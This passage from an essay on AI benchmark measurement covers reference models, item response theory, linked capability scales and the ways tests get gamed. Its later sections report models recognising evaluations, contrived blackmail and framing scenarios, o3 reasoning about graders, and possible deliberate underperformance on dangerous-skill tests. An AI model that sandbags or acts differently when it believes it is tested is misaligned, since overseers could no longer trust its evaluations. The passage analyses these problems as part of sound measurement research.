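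Something similar could have happened with models X and Y. Suppose laboratory A's harness often rejects the reference system's old-fashioned way of writing answers, B's harness accepts it, and both accept the way newer models write. The reference then scores 40 per cent at A and 50 at B, although the two laboratories' conditions are equivalent for X and Y. The raw scores correctly put Y ahead, and the correction reverses that order.

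The opposite failure occurs when a difference between laboratories affects the new models but not the reference. For example, two other laboratories, C and D, might use the same items. C has a plain scaffold, while D has a better one that lets a strong model plan and check its work. The reference is too weak to benefit from D's scaffold.

| | At C, plain scaffold | At D, better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
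| Reference | 40% | 40% |
| Stronger new model | **70%** | 81% |
| Weaker new model | 66% | **78%** |

C has tested only the stronger model and D only the weaker one, so the laboratories publish the figures in bold. The reference has the same score at both laboratories, so their conditions look identical and the correction changes nothing. The model with 78 per cent appears to be ahead by 0.42 in log-odds, though the other model is better with either scaffold. A careful reader might have suspected the scaffolds if there had been no reference, but the reference seems to prove that they made no difference.

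This kind of failure is likely in practice. AISI found that older models gained little from large token budgets that newer models used well, so an old reference system's scores would tend not to reflect the differences in conditions that matter most for the newest models.

A shared reference also can't reconcile tests that measure different things. *The feasibility of harmonizing gluten ELISA measurements* describes an attempt to make commercial gluten tests agree by using one reference material. Agreement rose from 0 to 78 per cent for one pair of tests whose results were already strongly correlated, but fell from 78 to 28 per cent for a pair with a much weaker correlation. A shared reference might similarly reduce agreement between two AI laboratories that both claim to test "reasoning", one with logic puzzles and the other with legal cases.

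Medical laboratories check for commutability by measuring the reference and a range of real samples with both procedures. If the reference lies outside the pattern of the samples, they don't use it for that pair of procedures. Linsinger and colleagues used 42 blood samples and 18 vials of reference material, but most of their comparisons were still inconclusive because the uncertainty was too large for the limits they had set. Two AI laboratories could do the same check by running a dozen or more models under each laboratory's conditions and seeing whether the reference model's log-odds shift about as much as the others' do. They would have to repeat this whenever either laboratory changed its scaffold or a new generation of models arrived. Several reference models of different strengths would give some protection, because a difference in conditions that helped only the strong ones would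 make the references disagree. Epoch AI's capability index already uses many models as anchors.

The reference also has to go through the same process as the models whose scores it corrects. *Harmonizing Newborn Screening Laboratory Proficiency Test Results* used shared reference materials to adjust results from laboratories that test newborns for disease. Several laboratories remained outliers after the adjustment, and some of them had measured the reference materials on one instrument and the test samples on another. An AI laboratory would make the same mistake if it updated its harness but reused last year's score for the reference.

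### Keeping a model for years

SPEC could lose its reference machine without much harm, because the benchmark programs are fixed and the machine's times on them are recorded. But an AI reference system has to keep working, because every laboratory must be able to run it on tests that don't exist yet.

Most leading models are available only through their developers' servers, and a developer can alter or withdraw them. In October 2025, Anthropic retired the year-old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was included in AILuminate's first results. A hosted reference would also give one company control over the standard used to measure its competitors, and laboratories with secret test items would have to send them to that company's servers.

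Open weights solve the problem of withdrawal. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file can keep it indefinitely and check that every copy is identical. But the weights are only part of a system. In the MLCommons results, Ministral 8B got Fair when tested alone and Good with a filter on its output. The results also include a version of Llama 3.1 that stores its parameters at reduced precision. The name "Ministral 8B" would therefore not be enough to define a reference. Laboratories would also have to fix the filter, the precision, the instructions that come before each request, and the way the model picks its next word.

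Identical weights and settings can still give different answers, because computers round the results of arithmetic. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant figures adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds it to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. A model performs billions of such additions for each word, and their order depends on the chip, the software, and how many requests the machine is handling. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different. Laboratories can average out much of this by running the reference many times, but averaging won't remove a consistent effect, such as a loss of ability at low precision.

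The hardest problem is that a frozen model falls further behind every year. This matters little for SPEC, because a stopwatch can time a machine 1,000 times faster than the reference as well as one twice as fast. Test scores, however, cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, and two years later the leading model solved 97 per cent. A test hard enough to separate today's leading models would probably leave GPT-4o close to zero, where its log-odds are nearly impossible to measure. On 100 items, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.20 for a reference that scores 50 per cent and 0.71 for one that scores 2 per cent. If the reference solves nothing, its log-odds are minus infinity and the correction cannot be calculated. On a test easy enough for the reference, the leading models all score close to 100 per cent, and their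 log-odds become hard to measure instead.

### The kilogram and its replacement

Metrologists used a frozen reference for the kilogram from 1889 to 2019. It was the mass of a single platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, kept in a vault outside Paris. Countries held copies and occasionally sent them back for comparison. Over about a century, the masses of the prototype and its copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms, or 5 parts in 100 million. Nobody could tell how much of the change was in the prototype, because its mass was one kilogram by definition.

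On 20 May 2019 a new definition took effect, which fixes the value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, at exactly $6.62607015 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. A laboratory can now measure a mass $m$ with a Kibble balance, which compares mechanical with electrical power:

$$mgv = VI$$

Here $g$ is the local acceleration due to gravity, $v$ is the speed at which a coil moves through a magnetic field in one stage of the measurement, $V$ is the voltage this produces, and $I$ is the current needed to hold up the mass in the other stage. Quantum effects tie $V$ and $I$ to the Planck constant, so the laboratory needs no cylinder. Before the change, metrologists measured the constant in terms of the old kilogram, by independent methods, until the results agreed closely. The new kilogram therefore matched the old one to within the measurement uncertainty.

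A file of model weights doesn't change over time and its copies are identical, so in that respect it is a better reference than the metal cylinder that used to define the kilogram. But metrologists could retire the cylinder because they had a constant of nature to replace it. No known constant fixes an amount of reasoning ability or hacking skill, so we can only replace an old reference model with a newer one.

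Laboratory medicine regularly has to replace its reference materials because it uses them up. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) covers how to check a new batch before it replaces the old one. AI laboratories could likewise run the old and new reference models side by side for a time and publish the gap between them in log-odds. If each gap had a standard error of 0.1, four replacements in a row would produce a combined standard error of 0.2, about the size of X's lead over Y.

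However, a new batch of blood is meant to be as similar as possible to the last, while a new reference model would be chosen because it is stronger, and its advantage would vary from test to test. In CAISI's results, Opus 4.6 was 0.65 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in log-odds on the software test PortBench and 1.03 behind it on one of the mathematics tests. If one of those models had replaced the other as the reference, no single conversion figure could have put old results on the new scale.

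## Keeping one scale while the tests change

School testing agencies have a similar problem. They can't set the same questions for ever, because teachers come to know them and the curriculum changes, but parents and ministers still want to know whether pupils are improving. The agencies therefore write new questions for each round and try to report the results on the old scale, which psychometricians call linking. AI laboratories could also fix the scale and let the questions change, which offers a way round the conflict in the second premise, that a reference must be permanent and also stay informative.

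### Anchors

To link two tests, an agency needs something common to both, called an anchor. Suppose pupils averaged 68 per cent last year and 62 per cent this year, on papers that share 20 questions. If both groups got 65 per cent of the shared questions right, they are probably about equally able, and the new questions are probably harder. If this year's pupils also did six points worse on the shared questions, they are probably weaker.

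The anchor can also be a group of people who sit both tests. This is awkward with children, who get tired and learn from the first test, but an AI model can sit any number of tests without remembering them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models this way in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They had the answers of more than 3,000 models to five benchmarks, which was too much data to analyse at once, so they divided the items into blocks of at least 100 and estimated the difficulties in each block separately. They could then put the blocks on one scale because every model had answered every item.

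A single reference system has to keep working for as long as the scale is in use, but an anchor model only has to last long enough to link one year's tests to the next. Evaluators can retire the models that link the 2026 and 2027 tests before anyone writes the 2028 tests, as long as other models link the 2027 and 2028 tests.

### Ability minus difficulty

The usual tool for linking is item response theory, which CAISI used to combine its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use its simplest form, the Rasch model:

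$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\beta_x)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $\beta_x$ is the difficulty of item $x$, and the log-odds of success are $\theta_m-\beta_x$. A model therefore succeeds half the time on an item whose difficulty equals its ability, 73 per cent of the time on an item one unit easier, and 27 per cent on an item one unit harder.

In the example below, models P and Q have taken both an old test and a new one. Model R is new and has taken only the new test. Model S took only the old test, and its developer has since withdrawn the model. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat all items within a test as equally hard. Log-odds are in brackets.

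| | Old test | New test | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% (0.41) | 30% (−0.85) | 1.25 |
| Model Q | 80% (1.39) | 54% (0.16) | 1.23 |
| Model R | | 75% (1.10) | |
| Model S | 40% (−0.41) | | |

The new test is harder by about the same amount for both shared models, 1.24 on average. Adding this to R's 1.10 gives 2.34 on the old scale, so we would expect R to score 91 per cent on the old test. R is therefore 2.74 ahead of S, although the two never took the same test.

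Suppose Q had scored 65 per cent on the new test instead of 54. The differences for P and Q would then be 1.25 and 0.77. The gap between them could be due to chance, since with 100 items on each test its standard error is about 0.44, nearly as large as the gap. In that case the best estimate is still a plain shift, now averaging 1.01, and R's expected score on the old test is 89 per cent. Alternatively, the new test may spread models further apart. Log-odds on the new test would then rise by 1.5 for every 1.0 on the old, and R's expected score on the old test would be 85 per cent.

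Item response theory can account for this stretching by giving each item a slope as well as a difficulty. Li and colleagues add a third number for the chance of guessing correctly, which matters on multiple-choice items. But a straight line always fits two shared models perfectly, so the data can't show whether the line is right.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains the best-known linked scale for AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They treat each benchmark as if it were one large item:

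$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well over a narrow range of capability and poorly outside it.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, since hardly anyone runs a 2023 model on a 2025 benchmark or the reverse. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because these would do little to link the benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used consistent methods, but others came from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models. Linking therefore does not remove the need to agree on test conditions.

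The scores alone can't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences unchanged, and so leaves every predicted score unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also changes nothing. Somebody therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. In the paper, an old benchmark called WinoGrande has a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set two fixed points on a thermometer. Any other model's index is then

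$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The paper's estimates are 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. Those figures put GPT-4o at about 129.0, close to the 128.8 in Epoch AI's more recent table.

Epoch refits all the data together each time it adds results, and warns that a model's index may shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed. The two fixed points make these shifts less obvious. Suppose new results raised GPT-5's estimated capability from 2.65 to 2.75 and left all other estimates unchanged. GPT-5 would still have an index of 150 by definition, but the index of a newer model with an estimated capability of 3.00 would fall from 158.3 to 155.3.

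Epoch's table gives GPT-4o an uncertainty interval from about 124 to 131 but gives none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scale's fixed point. Uncertainty about Claude 3.5 Sonnet still affects every score measured against it, just as uncertainty about the metal cylinder that weighed one kilogram by definition affected every mass measured against the cylinder.

Published scores change. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had an index of 160 and that Claude Fable 5 had beaten it by one point. Epoch's later table lists them at 161.7 and 162.5. These changes of 1.7 and 1.5 points are small compared with the intervals, which run from about 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5, but they are larger than the one-point lead ProPakistani reported.

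Wang and colleagues avoid such movement by holding the old difficulties fixed. They had nine reference models attempt each item in a bank 40 times, and used the results to set the items' difficulties. The items test refusing harmful requests, following instructions and resisting flattery. A new model can be scored on the bank without changing other models' scores. If it is too strong or too weak for the bank, a search program writes harder or easier items, and the nine reference models attempt those too so that they can be placed on the scale. This keeps old results unchanged, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original difficulties. The ageing reference system is a problem here too, because nobody can tell how hard an item is if all nine models always fail it.

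A single number for capability leaves out some information, and Ho and colleagues checked how much. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation explained about 81 per cent of the variation on average. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A model's place on the index therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. Adding several coding tests would favour Claude, even if every score were correct. Dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its weight.

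### How well the links hold

METR, an independent evaluator, provides a good test of a link because it changed its own scale and published results for both versions. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Version 1.0 dates from March 2025 (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), and METR released version 1.1 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). For the new version, it added tasks, repaired or removed others that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and moved the test to different software. It remeasured 14 of its 33 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old uncertainty intervals.

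Costa compared the two versions for seven models, using the logarithm of the time horizon. If version 1.1 had changed every horizon by the same percentage, the slope of the new figures against the old would be 1. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one model gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model produced the result. On the fitted line, a model whose horizon was eight times another's on version 1.0 has a horizon about 12 times the other's on version 1.1.

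This doesn't contradict METR, because each new estimate can fall within a wide interval even if the estimates together show that the scale has stretched. But anyone who joined old figures for early models to new figures for recent ones would get a distorted trend. *LessWrong*-style commentary has made much of the update, in which *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. Costa's slope would turn growth of 3 times a year into 3.8 times, so a stretched scale could explain only a small part of that difference.

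Seven models are too few to measure a stretch precisely. Costa calculates that with seven, a slope must differ from 1 by about 25 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. To detect a difference of 10 per cent, evaluators would need roughly 23 to 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of abilities stayed the same. They would need fewer if they chose models spread across the old scale, which is easier to arrange before a test changes than after.

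The answer can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, close to a plain shift, but 1.31 in raw percentages. Because the two tests differ in content as well as difficulty, he treats the comparison as a stress test, not as proof that the tests measure the same thing.

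Even with a sound method, having too few AI models, or models that are too similar, can be a problem. Psychometricians developed item response theory for exams with thousands of candidates, whereas an AI benchmark may have thousands of items and only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 such situations, based on six real benchmarks, and tried four estimation methods. The classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable rankings and estimates of item difficulty when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

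*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from simulated leaderboards of 15 models, each run with some of six scaffolds on 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated abilities correlated with the true ones at 0.99, and the estimated difficulties at 0.96. This shows that a few models can be enough when the design is good and the statistical assumptions are roughly right. The results are less reassuring about real leaderboards, where nobody knows the true abilities and evaluators rarely choose combinations of models and scaffolds to help with linking.

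Repeating questions also helps. Evaluators can ask a model the same question many times, which they could not do with a pupil, and estimate its probability of answering correctly. In simulations with 100 questions, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) compared estimates based on these probabilities with estimates based on a single pass or fail per question. With the simplest item response model, the pass-or-fail estimates needed at least 64 AI models to match the accuracy that the probability-based estimates reached with two. Repeating questions takes more computation, but it may be easier than finding another 62 suitable models.

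The shared models must also stay unchanged between the two tests, which is hard to guarantee when a developer hosts them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the method to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and uses it, among other things, to detect unannounced changes to models. An agency could run a similar check on the shared models before relying on them.

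### A scale that changed under the same name

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, combines each model's test results into one index. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, wanted to use the index to study how quickly AI models lose their share of revenue as better ones appear. They rebuilt its history from Internet Archive copies of web pages and found that they couldn't use it directly, because it had gone through three named versions since 2024. It had also changed scale at least five more times without changing its name, in September and October 2025 and in February, July and October 2026.

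The changes were large. When Zhang and colleagues compared the same models' scores just before and after each change, the median ratio of new score to old was between 0.56 and 0.88. At the lowest of these ratios, a model with a score of 60 would drop to about 34. A better model released the next week with a score of 45 would look worse to anyone who remembered the 60.

Zhang and colleagues repaired the series in two ways, both using models that had scores on each side of a break. First, they estimated a fixed effect for each model and each date, so that the date effects absorbed the changes of scale. Second, they fitted an item response model to the individual benchmark results, with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o as zero. GPT-4o was a useful anchor because it had results on 17 items spanning 2024 to 2026. The two scales ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

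The repair worked because some models had scores on both scales and somebody had archived the pages. An organisation that publishes an index could spare its readers this work by giving each scale a version number and publishing the shared models' scores on both the old and new scales, as METR did.

### The reading scores of 1986

An anchor can also fail when its questions have not changed. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track changes in what they know. According to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), the 1986 reading results seemed to show a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. The officials in charge doubted that reading had worsened so much in two years and delayed the report on these results.

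Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988) reported that most members of an expert panel investigating the declines blamed changes in the test's design and administration, which they thought might have especially affected poorer students. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, objected that the declines were real.

NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to settle the matter. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that the new analysis found a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, followed by a return to the 1984 level. The analysts attributed the much larger falls in the original results mainly to asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) likewise traced the drop partly to changes in order and context. The analysts' advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," became a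 maxim. They admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its trend report.

The analysts' practical recommendation was milder than the maxim, which taken literally would rule out linking. They advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after the questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments, so that each change would overlap with what came before. An AI evaluator could do the same by running a new benchmark alongside the old one for a generation of models before relying on the new one.

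The episode also suggests changing one thing at a time. METR changed its tasks and its testing software together, so the seven-model comparison can't show which change stretched the scale. Running the old tasks on the new software would have separated the two effects.

NAEP eventually kept two series. One preserved the old reading and mathematics tests so that results remained comparable back to the early 1970s, while the other followed changes in the curriculum. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, notes that the two use different scales and that their trend lines don't quite match where they overlap. The mismatch is useful because it shows how far the trend depended on the choice of test, which a single series would have hidden.

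### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Perrier's objection to leaderboards, that they give an order but not distances, also applies to a perfectly linked scale. *A New Approach to Avoiding Problems of Scale in Interpreting Trends* (1988) raised a similar worry about the American reading data, warning that it is difficult to draw policy conclusions from scales that are "not uniquely determined".

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, and explains that in theory a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. But this linearity comes from the choice of curve. Let $A_m = e^{C_m}$ and $B_b = e^{D_b}$. The equation for the index then becomes

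$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{A_m^{\alpha_b}}{A_m^{\alpha_b}+B_b^{\alpha_b}}$$

Both versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could be evidence for one over the other. Yet models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale have values of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second, so progress that is steady on the first scale accelerates on the second.

The choice affects ordinary claims about progress. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, and they give a formula for the conversion. Applied to three OpenAI models, it gives these figures:

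| Model | Capability | Predicted time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 |

In capability units, the step from GPT-4 to o1 is nearly twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5. In minutes of task length, the second step is more than three times as large as the first. Minutes are at least a real unit, but a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable.

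The objection is correct, but many uses of a scale don't need equal steps. Every version of the scale puts the models in the same order, which is enough for a customer choosing between two of them. It is also enough to express a lag in months. When CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as a model released eight months earlier, it needed to find the model's equal and look up a date. The same applies to the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability, which Ho and colleagues estimate has fallen about sixfold a year. An analyst has to recognise the same level of capability in two different years, but doesn't have to know how far that level is from any other. (Their particular estimate does assume a straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of computing power, and it is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.)

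Ho and colleagues point out that many applications don't require the numbers to have an intuitive meaning. For users who want one, Epoch publishes curves that convert an index value back into expected scores on each benchmark.

Forecasting is harder because the choice of scale changes the forecast. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gain 0.55 capability units a year. Starting from GPT-5, another year at that rate would bring the predicted time horizon to about 23 hours. If the horizon instead grew by the same number of minutes as in the year before, it would reach only 5.6 hours. A forecaster needs a scale on which past progress has been regular, even if its unit has no deeper meaning, and can check this against data held back from the fit. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, they slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably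 because developers had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Claims that progress is speeding up depend most on the choice of scale, because they compare the sizes of steps at different points on it. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On another scale that fitted the scores equally well, the change could be larger, smaller or absent. New benchmarks that happened to suit the newer models could also have contributed to the increase. Even if we accept the scale, the method wrongly detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

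## When the thing measured responds to the measurement

A frozen suite, a reference system and a linked scale all work only if a model has some level of ability that a test can measure without changing it. An obvious objection is that an AI model's behaviour is not a physical constant, so a convention borrowed from physics cannot apply to it.

In that form, the objection is too weak to rule out a fixed test. The standard atmosphere has served pilots for about a century, even though the weather changes, because it fixes a reference profile without requiring the actual air to match it. A fixed test likewise doesn't require models to stay the same, and we retest them because they change.

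The air at 5,000 m did not change when ICAO published a standard density for that altitude, but AI developers do react to published tests, and their models can react to being tested. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, point out that school exams and AI benchmarks both rest on the assumption that ability stays fixed during the measurement, and argue that this assumption is breaking down in both. Pupils learn from practice tests, and models improve on a benchmark after exposure to its items.

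A reaction doesn't automatically spoil a comparison. Let $Y$ be a model's score, $T$ the score it would get if nothing had reacted, and $e$ the error that the reaction adds. For two models,

$$Y_1 - Y_2 = (T_1 - T_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are equal, they cancel, and only the absolute figures are wrong, as with two altimeters in the same cold air. If they differ, the comparison is wrong too. So we need to know whether each kind of reaction affects all models equally.

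### Developers aim at the test

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, traces this to the gap between an ability and any set of tasks used to measure it. Mathematical reasoning is broader than any exam, so a developer whose sales depend on exam scores has a reason to train for the exam rather than for the broader ability.

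Suppose an ability covers ten kinds of task and a published test covers two of them. Two developers start with models that score 50 per cent on every kind, and each can add a total of 50 percentage points across the ten. One developer spreads the points evenly, and the other puts them all into the two tested kinds.

| | Score on the published test | Average over all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spread evenly | 55% | 55% |
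| Effort spent on the test | 75% | 55% |

The models are equally good on average, but their scores differ by 20 points. If both developers had trained for the test, both would have reported 75 per cent. A customer would then correctly conclude that the models are equally good, but would overestimate how well either performs on other work.

Neither developer needed to see any test items, so this problem is separate from contamination, and keeping the items secret solves only part of it. A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab describes the Ladder algorithm, which lets the keeper of a secret test reuse it safely for some time. The keeper publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best so far by a clear margin, so a developer who submits many slightly different models learns little about the items. But the developer still knows what sort of question to expect. Replacing the items every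 month doesn't prevent this, because each retired batch gives the developer more examples of the same sort. The chapter suggests publishing a description of the ability and some sample tests, while keeping the real mix of tasks secret.

Some of what people call Goodhart's law would occur even if every developer ignored the test. If 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between models and the rest is noise, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 7 points better than average. A buyer who picks the top scorer is therefore selecting partly for luck.

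Evidence of gaming in practice is harder to interpret than the theory suggests. A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab cites an index of AI developers' transparency, on which scores jumped after the first release. The chapter attributes the jump to companies learning which indicators counted. That may be right, but a company that publishes information to raise its score still makes that information public.

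Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that optimising a model for tests can improve the behaviour the tests are meant to measure. They built AI agents that tried to correct ten faults in a model, such as deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and kept adjusting the method to raise the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer staged conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

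This is good evidence against the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which a target is worthless as a measure. But the conditions were favorable, because the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks and Chen and colleagues had held back other tests to check the result. A company with a year to beat a single published number has more opportunity to find shortcuts. Companies also differ in how much they care about any given leaderboard, so the error probably varies among them.

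### Models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In October 2025 it led Anthropic to withhold results from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, as the company explained in its report on the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests used three families of contrived scenario, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three, Haiku often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised many of the scenarios without mentioning it, and did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

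In a March 2026 post, OpenAI studied where such remarks come from by examining a stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. During that stretch, the share of alignment evaluations in which o3 mentioned the test rose from about 2% to about 20%, although it had not trained on evaluations of that kind. On capability tests, o3 never said it was in an alignment test. Its broader habit of reasoning about graders and hidden checks grew on both kinds of test.

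In one of the scenarios, later safety training eliminated nearly all of this reasoning and most of the bad behaviour. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its suspicions.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI reports that this awareness influenced how often o3 misbehaved, but in several scenarios the model reasoned a great deal about its graders and misbehaved about as often as before. A model may also guess wrongly what the graders want. If it infers that a high score would bring restrictions, it may underperform on purpose, and a test of dangerous skills would then make it seem less dangerous than it is.

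Evaluation awareness affects some models more than others. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for four models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge model rates the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means awareness seems to have shaped a particular choice.

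| Model | Transcripts rated 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

If two models recognise a test equally often and react in the same way, the error cancels in a comparison between them. It probably doesn't cancel between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2, because awareness of being tested shaped choices in 11 per cent more of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Comparisons between generations are therefore the least trustworthy, and an old reference system can't correct them, because it may not recognise the tests at all.

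### Unequal scores at equal ability

A test can also suit one group of test-takers better than another. Psychometricians say that a test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer each item correctly, whatever group they belong to. A word problem about cricket may fail this condition, because a good mathematician who has never seen the game could get it wrong. Unlike training for a test, this problem isn't a reaction to the measurement, but it also has no counterpart in altimetry, since the same pressure acts on every capsule.

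In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty, $\theta_m - \beta_x$. A lack of invariance adds a third term:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m - \beta_x + \delta_{x,f}$$

Here $\delta_{x,f}$ is the advantage that item $x$ gives to models of family $f$, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Invariance means that every $\delta$ is zero. Suppose two equally able models from different families each have an even chance on all 100 items of a test. If 20 of the items instead favour the first model by one unit and handicap the second by one unit, the first has a 73 per cent chance on those items and the second 27 per cent, so their expected scores are about 55 and 45. Another 20 items with the opposite bias would restore the tie, so the outcome depends on which items the test's makers happened to include.

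Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for this effect in five well-known benchmarks, using answers from thousands of models in five families. They estimated how much each item favored some families over others, after allowing for differences in ability along many dimensions. They then rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest family effects, balanced by subject and difficulty. To avoid circularity, they chose the items using models from half of the owners and scored models from the other half. As a control, they repeated the scoring on 1,000 random selections with the same number of items.

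The table shows how often the order changed for pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed, items with small family effects | Reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
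| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order of a close pair was almost random. Part of this is unrelated to families, because close pairs within a family also reversed more often than expected from the random selections. But the overall rankings hardly changed. Only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of all comparisons between families reversed, and no family gained consistently across the benchmarks. This problem would often reverse a lead of half a point, but usually not a lead of seven points.

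Zheng and Yang avoid calling the items unfair. A family that does unusually well on questions about law may simply be better at law, and a buyer who needs legal work would want the test to reflect that.

Truong and colleagues give a more dramatic example, but it doesn't hold up. They report that about 8.8 per cent of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. One grader accepted an answer of 7 dollars but rejected the same answer written as 7.00. After removing these items, they report that DeepSeek-R1 rises from ninth place to second and its score from 80.9 to 94.6 per cent. But even if the model had failed every item they removed, its score on the rest would be 80.9/91.2, or 88.7 per cent, which would put it seventh, so something else must account for most of the rise in rank.

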